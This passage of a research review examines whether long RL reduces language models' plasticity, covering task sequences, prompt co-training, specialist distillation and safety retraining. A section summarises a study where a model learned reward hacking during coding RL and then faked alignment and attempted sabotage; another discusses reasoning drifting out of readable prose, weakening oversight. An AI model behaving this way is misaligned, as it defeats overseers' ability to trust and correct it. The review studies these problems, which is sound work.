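These studies probably describe at least two different problems, perhaps three. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured plasticity in the strict sense, by giving the model a fixed amount of training on data it did not generate. Springer and colleagues mostly measured how easily fine-tuning damages old knowledge. Liu and colleagues measured improvement under RL, which depends on the variety of the model's own rollouts as well as on its ability to learn.

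Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as another case of plasticity loss. They note that their law predicts 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, close to where OLMo-1B began to suffer from overtraining, but the law is uncertain enough that this could easily be a coincidence. Rofin and colleagues take close to the opposite view, describing overtrained models as more plastic because they learn new features and lose old ones more readily.

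The causes seem to differ as well. The models in the Vietnamese experiment lost plasticity even though their learning rate stayed constant after each warm-up, so learning-rate decay can't have been responsible. In the overtraining experiments, decay appears to account for much of the harm. The over-trained SFT model had lost almost all of its entropy, a problem that isn't needed to explain either of the other results.

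Sharpness could still connect forgetting and loss of plasticity, because steps that overshoot could both erase old knowledge and slow new learning. Liu and colleagues argue that excessive SFT leads to a sharp region of the loss landscape, but they infer this from the size of the weight changes without measuring curvature. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues didn't measure curvature either, but measuring it in their checkpoints would show whether it rises before the Vietnamese results begin to worsen.

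It is also unclear how much a fragile pretrained model would degrade in RL, since the overtraining studies fine-tuned their models on written examples. RL with moderate settings usually changes the principal directions of the weights less than SFT does and preserves more of the model's earlier skills. If it also moves the weights a shorter distance, the approximation that Watts and colleagues use implies less forgetting at the same curvature. Most of the damage from long pretraining might then occur during SFT, before the first RL update.

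## Does RL on one task make the next task harder to learn?

In most task sequences that researchers have tested, RL on one task did not make the next task much harder to learn. The main exception is a language model that trained on mathematics and then failed completely at a fact-checking task. That experiment is close to a direct test of plasticity after RL, but lost plasticity is only one of several possible causes of the failure.

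### A failure after mathematics

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters using RL on mathematics or physics. They then gave each resulting checkpoint 400 steps of fresh RL on HoVer-hard. For comparison, they trained a base model directly on HoVer-hard. In HoVer-hard, the model reads a claim and a summary of an initial search, then writes one more search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check the claim.

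After RL on mathematics, accuracy on HoVer-hard dropped to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. After RL on physics, it reached 19.9%. RL from the base model peaked at 19.7% in a separate experiment, so the physics training seems to have done little or no harm.

The paper repeats the test on checkpoints from its own method, Fast-Slow Training (FST). After FST on mathematics, the model learned HoVer-hard about as well as the base model did. After FST on physics, it reached 24.2% and was still improving at the end. The second stage used ordinary RL in every case, so the difference must come from the weights the first stage produced.

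### Letting prompts carry part of the learning

FST trains a model's weights and its prompts together, in a repeating cycle:

1. The current model attempts a set of problems with several candidate prompts.
2. A second language model reads the failed attempts and proposes small edits to the prompts.
3. The method keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems.
4. The weights go through six steps of RL, with the rollouts for each problem divided equally among those prompts.

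The weights $\theta$ and the set of prompts $\Phi$ share one objective:

$$\max_{\theta,\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\ \phi\sim\Phi,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\phi)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a prompt drawn at random from the set and $r$ is the reward for response $y$ to problem $x$. On HoVer-hard, the prompts came to include advice such as using the exact titles of Wikipedia articles. The weights then didn't have to store that advice. With the trained weights and the evolved prompts together, the model scored 21.2%, compared with 11.6% for the weights alone and 10.6% for the prompts alone.

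At equal reward, the KL divergence from the base model was up to 70% lower with FST than with RL. Tiwari and colleagues argue that weights that move less stay more plastic. But part of the preserved plasticity could reflect the weights having learned less. In a run on CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of Python functions, the FST weights scored only 25.1% without their prompts, while ordinary RL reached 38.1%.

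The explanation fits the mathematics result worst, although FST made the biggest difference there. On mathematics, RL and FST had about the same KL divergence at any given reward, and nearly all of FST's gain came from the weights. The FST checkpoint could still learn HoVer-hard, so distance from the base model doesn't seem to explain why the RL checkpoint couldn't. However, the researchers measured this distance on mathematics problems, and the two checkpoints might have differed more on HoVer-hard prompts.

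### What the fall to zero could mean

Accuracy fell below its starting level, which looks more like unstable training than a loss of the ability to learn. A network that had only lost that ability should have stayed near its starting accuracy. The drop means the updates were still changing the model's behaviour, but in a harmful direction.

A shortage of rewards could then have kept accuracy at zero. The standard Qwen3-8B model solves only about 2.6% of HoVer-hard problems before training. If every problem had that success rate, 81% of groups of eight rollouts would contain no success, leaving about six groups to learn from in a batch of 32 problems. At a success rate of 0.1%, the model would get about one such group every four batches. The runs had no KL penalty to pull the model back, so even a small early drop could have been enough to keep it from recovering.

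The model might also have lost the ability to answer in the format HoVer-hard requires, which is a search query inside a code block. In the mathematics runs, it had to put its final answer in a box. Those runs also started from a custom model that was worse at following instructions than the standard Qwen3-8B used for physics. Format alone does not fully explain the result, because the FST model had practised boxed answers too. But it had practised them under many different prompts, which may have made it better at following new instructions.

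Tiwari and colleagues don't report feature rank or dormant units for this test. They also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so one unlucky run could account for the result, and no one appears to have published a replication. Reading the failed responses would show whether the format was wrong. Training the mathematics checkpoint and its starting model on the same correct search queries would be a better test of plasticity. If both learned equally fast, the problem would lie in the RL run rather than in the network's ability to learn.

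### Switching tasks within one run

The researchers also trained a model continuously and changed the task every 200 steps, from HoVer to CodeIO to physics. Accuracy on CodeIO was 18.5% when that stage began. RL raised it by at most 2.6 points, and FST raised it by 21.3.

They then tried several changes to the RL run. The table shows accuracy on CodeIO at the end of all three stages, in percent.

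| Method | CodeIO |
|---|---:|
| RL | 20.4 |
| RL with 20% of each batch from earlier tasks | 19.1 |
| RL with a KL penalty | 20.2 |
| RL with one round of prompt improvement per task | 34.2 |
| FST | 40.6 |

Replaying earlier tasks is meant to prevent forgetting, but forgetting wasn't the problem, since every method kept its HoVer accuracy at 44% to 46%. The KL penalty was a test of whether limiting how much the model changes is enough. Its coefficient was only 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*, so a stronger penalty might have had more effect.

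Better prompts helped most, but they can raise accuracy without changing the weights. An improved prompt raised the untrained base model's accuracy on CodeIO from 22.8% to 30.2%. Much of the gap between RL and the methods with improved prompts may therefore come directly from the prompts, so this experiment is weaker evidence about plasticity than the two-stage test.

It also lacks a run that starts CodeIO from the base model, which would help show whether CodeIO is just slow to learn with RL. When the order was physics, CodeIO and then HoVer, RL again did poorly on CodeIO, finishing at 23.8%, but it reached 49.0% on HoVer, ahead of FST's 45.6%. If the model had been steadily losing plasticity, it should have had the most trouble with HoVer, its third task.

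Results were more encouraging on a longer sequence, in which a 4-billion-parameter model trained on six short reasoning tasks, such as counting letters and rotating a matrix, for 100 steps each. The model learned all six with RL. It finished 4.5 points higher on average with FST, mostly because RL levelled off at 80% on one task.

### Sequences with little or no loss

After RL on one task, agents have also learned a second one well. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TSRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on either household chores in AlfWorld or shopping in WebShop, then on the other task with GRPO or its variant DAPO. The table compares success rates on the second task with those of agents that learned it directly from the base model.

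| Method and task | From the base model | After RL on the other task |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO, WebShop | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| GRPO, AlfWorld | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| DAPO, WebShop | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| DAPO, AlfWorld | 86.8 | 88.2 |

Three of the four agents did better after earlier RL, and one did slightly worse. The GRPO agent began WebShop with a success rate of 2.8%, below the base model's 7.8%, and still finished ahead, so a poor start after RL on another task doesn't have to lead to a collapse. Both tasks involve acting over many turns, so skills from the first may have helped with the second and hidden a small loss of plasticity.

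In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested longer task sequences with robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They trained the models using GRPO with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small add-on matrices. One comparison method gave every task its own new parameters, so earlier tasks could neither help nor hurt, which makes it a good reference for plasticity. The table shows average success at the end of training, in percent.

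| Set of tasks | One task after another | New parameters for each task | All tasks together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spatial | 81.2 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Object | 93.2 | 92.4 | 95.7 |
| Long-horizon | 89.8 | 88.4 | 90.5 |

Training on one task after another worked at least as well as starting each task with new parameters. Doubling the training on the weakest task closed the larger gaps with joint training. These results are averages over three random seeds. The model also retained earlier tasks well in a sequence of 30.

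The result depended on the setup. When Hu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, success on the spatial tasks fell from 56.9% before training to 7.3% at the end. The total change to the weights was about nine times as large as with LoRA, so part of the drop may be due to a learning rate that was too high for full training. A much smaller model, with 12 million parameters, fell from 66.8% to 13.1%. Its measured forgetting was only 11.4 points, which suggests that it also failed to learn later tasks.

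In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA used RL to train general reasoning models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, coding and software engineering, in that order. Later stages rarely lowered the scores reached in earlier ones. Over the whole sequence, the smaller model gained 11.1 points on software engineering, which came last. This rules out a severe loss of plasticity, but the model might still have learned software engineering faster if that stage had come first.

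### Twins that receive the same rewards

How a model earns its rewards may matter as well as how much it trains. Schulz tested this with a design from an earlier experiment on dogs. Pairs of dogs received identical shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. Most of the dogs without control later failed to learn to escape shocks in a new setting.

Schulz used two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, and trained only some of their weights. Each copy played a game in which it chose A or B twice. The first copy had a 90% chance of a reward for choosing B and then A, and a 10% chance for anything else. The second copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens.

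The twin whose rewards had depended on its answers improved by 4.02 points more than its partner (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16). The difference was positive in all eight pairs. It was 3.02 points across eight other starting checkpoints and 3.90 points in a model about three times the size. The slower twins caught up after 16 updates, so the effect was on learning speed rather than the final result.

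Schulz added copies that received no rewards in the first game to test whether the twin with control had gained plasticity or the twin without control had lost it. The twin with control learned 3.81 points better than these copies. The twin without control did about the same as them (the difference was 0.56 points, and its interval included zero). Informative rewards had therefore made the model more plastic, and uninformative ones had done little damage.

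The twins had also practised different answers, because only one twin's rewards favoured choosing B and then A. Copies that imitated this twin's answers without its rewards gained 3.35 of the 3.81 points, so practising those answers could explain most of the benefit.

A second experiment removed that difference. Both twins in each of 16 pairs trained on the same prewritten answers in the same order, with two rewards per update. One twin's rewards always followed B and then A, while the other's were unrelated to the answers. The new task required three answers in a row, with three options each and a different prompt format. The twin with consistent rewards improved by 8.67 points more (interval 7.71 to 9.45) and did better in every pair.

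An ordinary evaluation would miss this difference. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the model's outputs become approximately

$$f(\theta+\Delta)\approx f(\theta)+J\Delta$$

The evaluation measures only $f(\theta)$, not the Jacobian matrix $J$, which determines how much a given weight change moves the outputs. In the first experiment, the faster twins started behind on two of the four sequences they had to learn, by 2.36 and 0.88 points. After four updates, they were ahead by 9.66 and 12.21 points. An evaluation before training would have ranked the slower twins higher on those two sequences.

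Before training began, Schulz used each copy's starting answers and Jacobian to predict its progress, and the predictions were close to the real results. Giving both copies the same Jacobian almost eliminated the predicted advantage, and swapping their Jacobians reversed it. This is good evidence that the difference came from how the weights responded to training.

Schulz suggests that unreliable graders could reduce the benefit of RL for later learning, since their rewards depend less on the answers. This is plausible but untested in realistic training. These experiments used short button games and 64 updates, and they didn't establish whether the benefit requires rewards or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would produce it.

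### A possible bottleneck in the output layer

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, propose a way in which earlier training could change a language model's response to later training. The error signal for every layer below the output layer first has to pass through that layer. If $W$ holds the output weights and $g$ is the error signal for a token (1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, minus the predicted probabilities), the share that gets through is

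$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert W^\top g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right]$$

Suppose an update should raise one token's score and lower another's by the same amount. If the two tokens have output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), then $R$ is 1. If earlier training has changed the second token's weights to (0.8, 0.6), $R$ falls to 0.2, because the layers below receive a weaker signal for distinguishing the two tokens.

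Ren and colleagues trained a model on about 100 million tokens of medical text from PubMed. As training went on, $R$ fell for mathematics, coding and general questions, and later checkpoints learned those tasks more slowly. Neither change appeared for medical text. Restoring the output layer to its original weights recovered part of the lost learning speed. Across models, tasks and checkpoints, this repair tended to help more where $R$ had fallen further (rank correlation 0.83).

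The repair is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the suspected cause directly. But it also restores weights that may matter for other reasons, and the Adam optimiser can partly compensate for weak gradients. The long training run was supervised, and RL's smaller changes might protect the output layer, so the measurement would need repeating after long RL. The mathematics checkpoint that failed on HoVer-hard would be a good one to measure first.

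### Training specialists separately

Many developers now avoid long sequences of RL tasks by training several specialists from one starting model and then combining them into a single student model. *DeepSeek-V4* and other 2026 reports describe combining the specialists through on-policy distillation. The student generates its own responses, and a specialist scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token.

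*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives the token-level advantage as

$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the teacher gives a token probability 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the advantage is −1.39. Unlike GRPO with a correct-or-incorrect reward, this method provides a signal even when every response is wrong.

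NVIDIA added distillation to its sequence of RL stages because scores still drifted as the number of tasks grew. Some stages shortened the model's reasoning and made it worse at mathematics, while training on human preferences could weaken instruction following. To recover the lost performance, NVIDIA used the best earlier checkpoint for each kind of task as a teacher.

Other developers separate the specialists from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, each trained with SFT and then GRPO. *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven specialists in a student that starts from the general SFT model, so the specialists' RL runs never update the student's weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

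According to *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), specialists are trained separately because improving a frontier model in every area at once is often difficult. This is a simpler explanation than plasticity loss, so the practice isn't evidence that RL damages plasticity. Separate training does limit the harm if plasticity loss occurs, because damage to the mathematics specialist can't slow the coding specialist's learning. Each specialist still has to remain trainable throughout its own run.

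Merging may not even require further training. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) computes the combined weights directly when the specialists share a base model. For each linear layer, it finds the weights that best reproduce the specialists' outputs on their own inputs. With specialist weights $W_i$ and average squared inputs $C_i=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, the least-squares solution is

$$W=\Big(\sum_i W_iC_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i C_i\Big)^{-1}$$

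For a layer with a single weight, suppose two specialists have weights of 2 and 4, and their average squared inputs are 3 and 1. The merged weight is (3 × 2 + 1 × 4) / (3 + 1) = 2.5, which is closer to the weight of the specialist with the larger inputs. The method needs only a few hundred of each specialist's own answers, and the merged model was more accurate on average than either of the two models it was merged from. Distillation by training is still necessary when the teachers and the student differ in size or architecture.

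## Does safety training still work after long RL, and can it be repeated?

Safety training still works on the reasoning models researchers have tried it on, but most of those models are small, and several learned to reason by imitation rather than through long RL. No published study appears to have applied the same safety training to checkpoints from different points in one RL run, so it is unknown whether a longer run makes a model harder to correct afterwards.

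RL for mathematics or coding may weaken refusals that a model learned earlier. This is forgetting, and the model may relearn the refusals quickly. Loss of plasticity is a concern only if new safety training works poorly after RL, or if each safety update in a series achieves less than the one before.

### How far training for skill erodes safety

Reasoning models tend to comply with harmful requests more often than chat models do. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared two 7-billion-parameter models on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions whose answers are scored from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. On questions about deception, the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.35. The gap doesn't show the effect of RL, because the reasoning model learned by imitating text from the larger DeepSeek-R1.

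Their comparison within a single model is more informative. Qwen3-8B can answer directly or reason first, using the same weights. It scored 0.90 on deception when it answered directly and 0.71 when it reasoned first. The lower score can't be due to a lost ability to refuse, since the same weights refused more often when the model answered directly.

Supervised training on harmless reasoning can also weaken refusals. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The models fulfilled more harmful requests after training, rising from 10.0% to 20.3% at 3 billion parameters and from 13.3% to 25.3% at 7 billion, while their reasoning stayed intact. Two runs at 14 billion parameters and two small models from other families did not show this combination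 of worse safety and intact reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states. A classifier for harmful versus harmless requests was still 98% accurate, but one for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The models still encoded whether a request was harmful but no longer refused on that basis. Feature collapse doesn't explain this damage, because it would have made the two kinds of request look alike. Penalizing movement along the direction that separates refusal from compliance restored safety and kept the reasoning gains.

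RL with verifiable rewards seems to damage safety less. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters after RL on mathematics or code, and found that safety held steady or improved across five sets of harmful prompts.

Their theory suggests when this should happen. Suppose the model first picks an approach $r$ to a prompt, and each approach has a fixed chance $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe. RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each approach by $w(r)=e^{g(r)/\beta}$, up to normalisation. The safety rate then changes by

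$$\Delta=\frac{\text{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where both terms are averages over the starting model. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Now take two equally likely approaches. One always succeeds and is safe 70% of the time, while the other always fails and is safe 90% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the successful approach rises to a probability of 0.73 and the safety rate falls from 80% to about 75%. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the successful approach takes over almost completely and the safety rate falls to 70%.

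The theory treats each prompt separately, so under its assumptions, rewarding correct algebra does not change the model's answer to a request for a weapon. In a real network, both prompts share weights, so updates on one can change the answer to the other. PPO's clipping can fail for the same reason. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof, but they test fairly mild training. For the models they trained themselves, Cho and colleagues used grade-school mathematics and stopped training early.

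Earlier safety training can protect a model during RL, because RL reinforces only what the model already produces. If a harmful response has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one about 0.8% of the time, compared with 57% if the probability is 1 in 10. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) calls this a safety buffer. It compared two 7-billion-parameter base models with their instruction-tuned versions under the same GRPO training and concluded that the buffer came from safety training, not model size. However, the direction of the effect depended on the environment's design, so earlier safety training isn't a reliable safeguard in every RL task.

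### SFT and RL as safety training

Jia and colleagues found that safety training worked on reasoning models with either SFT or RL. Both methods used prompts from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples. In SFT, the models learned to imitate STAR-1's written reasoning and answers. In RL, they generated their own responses, which were scored by a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer.

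The table includes percentage scores for AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests across 314 risk categories, and for two reasoning tests, GPQA (science) and AIME 2024 (mathematics).

| Model | Safety training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | none | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
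| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

RL produced safer models in every comparison, but SFT on the same prompts produced most of the safety gain. The choice of training examples mattered more than the choice between RL and SFT. SFT on another safety dataset, SafeChain, lowered Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49, and SFT on a third, R2D-R1, lowered its AIME score from 74.2% to 60.1%. Part of RL's advantage may come from the reward model, which supplies information that the written examples lack.

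The jump from 0.37 to 0.76 shows that the distilled model could learn safer behaviour from little data. Jia and colleagues didn't vary how much RL their models had received, so their result doesn't tell us the effect of long RL on that ability.

Entropy measurements by Jia and colleagues suggest a possible problem for later updates. They measured entropy at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where a model often reconsiders its reasoning. On unsafe prompts, average entropy at these words fell from 0.24 to 0.12 after SFT and to 0.09 after RL. On mathematics, RL barely changed it (3.12 to 3.00), while SFT lowered it to 2.73. Jia and colleagues interpret the drop on unsafe prompts as the model exploring fewer harmful continuations, which is desirable. But if developers later want to change how the model handles such prompts, its rollouts may vary too little for RL to work well. Training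 on written examples could still work.

### The safety tax

Safety training can make a reasoning model worse at reasoning, a cost that researchers call the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that low-rank adapters largely avoid it. LoRA adapters add the product of two thin matrices to each fixed weight matrix $W$:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

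Here $r$ is the rank of the change and $\alpha$ sets its scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 1 trains 8,192 numbers.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three distilled DeepSeek models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 LoRA made them about as safe and kept reasoning close to its original level, though it dropped slightly in a few cases, such as coding with the 14-billion-parameter model. Changing only the 16 middle layers was often enough.

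Their explanation is that refusing needs a change in very few directions. Full training changed the 14-billion-parameter model in many more. The stable rank of its weight changes, which is their total squared size divided by the squared size of the largest direction, was around 40 to 100 in most layers. In a simplified linear model, the harm from excess rank is roughly

$$\text{harm}\propto\frac{r-r_{\text{needed}}}{d}$$

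where $d$ is the number of directions that the existing skill uses. With three directions more than necessary, a skill spread over 300 directions suffers a thirtieth of the harm of one spread over 10. The theory predicts that LoRA should help less when the skill to preserve is simpler. Consistent with this, LoRA lost its advantage when the researchers gave refusal training to an ordinary instruction-following model.

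These results cover direct harmful requests, not attempts to trick the model. A rank-1 change may be enough to teach refusal but not subtler behaviour, such as reporting a failed test honestly.

Refusal examples also have a drawback that reasoning scores don't measure. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of safety data on Qwen3 models, using LoRA throughout. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, in percent. The first column averages harmful-response rates on three benchmarks.

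| Safety data | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 46.6 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| Plain refusals | 26.7 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
| SafeChain | 49.6 | 1.6 | 60.9 |
| STAR-1 | 30.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| The model's own safe answers (THINKSAFE) | 22.5 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

Training on plain refusals barely affected reasoning but made the model refuse most harmless requests in the test. THINKSAFE avoids this by training the model on examples it writes itself. It tells the model that a prompt is harmful and instructs it to refuse, keeps the responses that a separate safety classifier accepts, and then trains the model to give those responses without the instruction. It also trains on the model's normal answers to harmless prompts.

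Lee and colleagues justify this with KL divergence, much as Shenfeld and colleagues explain RL's mild effect on earlier skills. Of all policies that always respond safely, the one closest to the original model keeps that model's own safe responses in their original proportions. Imitating another model's safe answers moves the policy at least as far, and further when those answers are distributed differently from the model's own. The instruction to refuse also shifts the distribution somewhat, so THINKSAFE only approximates the closest safe policy.

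The success of this method suggests that safety repair may often be an easy test of plasticity. The models could already write safe answers when told to, so training only had to make such answers the default. A harder test would be to teach the model a safety rule that it can't follow even when instructed to.

Like safety training, training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses can weaken its other skills. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) sorted such pairs into groups by a risk score based on how strongly the starting model already favoured one of the two responses. Training on the lowest-risk group reduced general ability by 0.08 points, while training on another group reduced it by 0.84 points, although both improved preference accuracy by 3.33 points. A large loss of general ability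 may therefore be a sign of badly chosen data rather than a damaged network.

### Repair after reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic taught a model about possible hacks and then trained it with RL on some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including pretending to be aligned and attempting sabotage.

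Safety training on ordinary chat prompts fixed the model's behaviour in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved in agent tasks. More varied safety training worked better. Stopping the reward hacking itself also prevented the problem. So did telling the model during RL that hacking was acceptable, which kept the hacking from generalising to other misbehaviour.

This looks more like a gap in the training data than lost plasticity. The network learned the behavior in the chat examples, and it learned more when the examples were more varied. A network that had become hard to train should have had trouble learning from the chat examples too. A partial loss of plasticity is still possible. Researchers could check by training the hacking model and its pre-RL version on the same safety examples from agent tasks and comparing how many updates each needs.

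### When reasoning drifts away from ordinary prose

RL may make ordinary safety examples less familiar to a model by changing how it writes its reasoning. A reward for the final answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to stay readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define a model's drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

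where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt $x$. They prove that drift has no upper limit if the only requirement is that reward never falls. SFT has a limit, because the model must keep fitting a fixed set of texts. The proof shows that RL permits drift, not that it causes it, and it leaves out GRPO's KL penalty.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach. They conclude that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance, but the proof doesn't fully support this. Their measure includes the final answer, so it can rise while the reasoning stays the same. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. If the model's reasoning matches theirs but it answers correctly 99.9% of the time, its drift is 0.37. At 99.9999%, the drift is 1.06, and it keeps growing as the model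 approaches certainty. Sullivan and Koller reply that if human-like but faulty reasoning leads to a correct answer, the words have changed meaning. That may be true of problems people can't solve, but a model can also become more reliable on problems people can solve.

Sullivan and Koller measured readability more directly. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using either SFT or RL. They then asked three other small models to guess the final answer from increasingly long portions of each trained model's reasoning, without seeing the question.

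Reasoning from the RL-trained Llama and Gemma models was harder for outside models to follow than reasoning from the SFT versions, even when the checkpoints had similar accuracy. Separate RL runs of the same model were also worse at following one another's reasoning than separate SFT runs were. For Qwen, outside models could follow the RL and SFT versions almost equally well. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so much of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer. Sullivan and Koller suggest that this drift occurs mainly when RL has to discover new behaviour.

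The SFT models were trained on reasoning written for people, so the gap could come partly from SFT making the text clearer. A comparison with the untrained models would show how much RL itself had changed the models.

Sullivan and Koller didn't test safety training, but their definition implies one consequence for it. The average loss of a model on human-written text is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[-\ln\pi]=H(P_{\text{human}})+\text{LD}(\pi)$$

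The entropy $H$ of human text is fixed, so a model that has drifted further starts with a higher loss on examples written in ordinary prose. SFT would then have to change the model's style as well as its behaviour. This larger change could damage other skills, or the model might learn to write plain, safe reasoning only for prompts that resemble the safety examples.

Jia and colleagues report a result consistent with this concern. SFT on STAR-1, whose reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, raised the average AttaQ score of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39, but that of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite also assigned lower probability to the STAR-1 texts. However, it has a different architecture and was safer to begin with, so unfamiliar text is only one possible reason for the small gain.

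Training on the model's own responses would avoid the mismatch in style, but something still has to evaluate them. Jia and colleagues used a reward model that evaluates the reasoning as well as the answer, and the safety classifier in THINKSAFE checks the full response. If the reasoning became hard to read, either model could reward unsafe behaviour by mistake.

### Testing the effect of RL length

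The closest evidence on the effect of long RL on later learning comes from skills training. One model failed completely at fact-checking after RL on mathematics, but most other training sequences showed little loss. Safety training could differ because it often requires a model to stop doing something that used to earn reward.

To test directly whether safety training still works after long RL, researchers could save checkpoints from one run after, say, 0, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 steps, then apply the same safety training to each as the probe task. They would subtract each checkpoint's starting score from its final score so that a head start doesn't count as learning.

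The causes would be easier to separate if the test had three versions:

- SFT on human-written examples would show whether the network can learn from fixed data.
- SFT on safe answers that each checkpoint wrote itself would remove most of the difference in style.
- RL for safety would also depend on how varied the checkpoint's rollouts are.

If later checkpoints did worse only with human-written examples, language drift would be the likely cause. If they did worse only with RL, low entropy would be the more likely cause. A decline in all three would be good evidence of lost plasticity, especially if it also appeared on an unrelated probe task. The pre-RL checkpoint should share the later checkpoints' pretraining and SFT, since training too long in either stage can also affect later learning.

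### Repeated alignment updates

Continual alignment means updating a model repeatedly as preferences and safety rules change, while keeping the earlier behaviour that still applies. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from continual pretraining, which adds knowledge, and continual fine-tuning, which adds tasks. Some forgetting is desirable in continual alignment, because new preferences and rules can conflict with old ones that the model should then drop.

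Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tested such a reversal. Their method learns from a user's next message. As in on-policy distillation, each token's advantage compares a teacher's probability with the student's, but here the teacher is the same model after it has seen that message:

$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

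Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is token $i$ of the response, and $o$ is the user's reply. If the model opens an email with "Hey" and the user then asks for a formal tone, "Hey" gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely in similar situations.

Qwen3-4B was trained to write summaries for a simulated user who wanted concise, casual text. A judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. In a separate run, the user's preference switched to its opposite after 250 interactions, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned.

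They also taught Qwen3-8B three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. It learned all three and kept the earlier ones. However, they compared the model only with its own checkpoint from when each preference was introduced. To detect a gradual loss of plasticity, they would also have needed to teach the third preference to a fresh copy and compare how quickly the two learned.

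These results are encouraging for small updates to style. The model could already write both casually and formally, and a few hundred interactions is very little training. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could exploit the same adaptability to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, so high plasticity isn't always good for safety.

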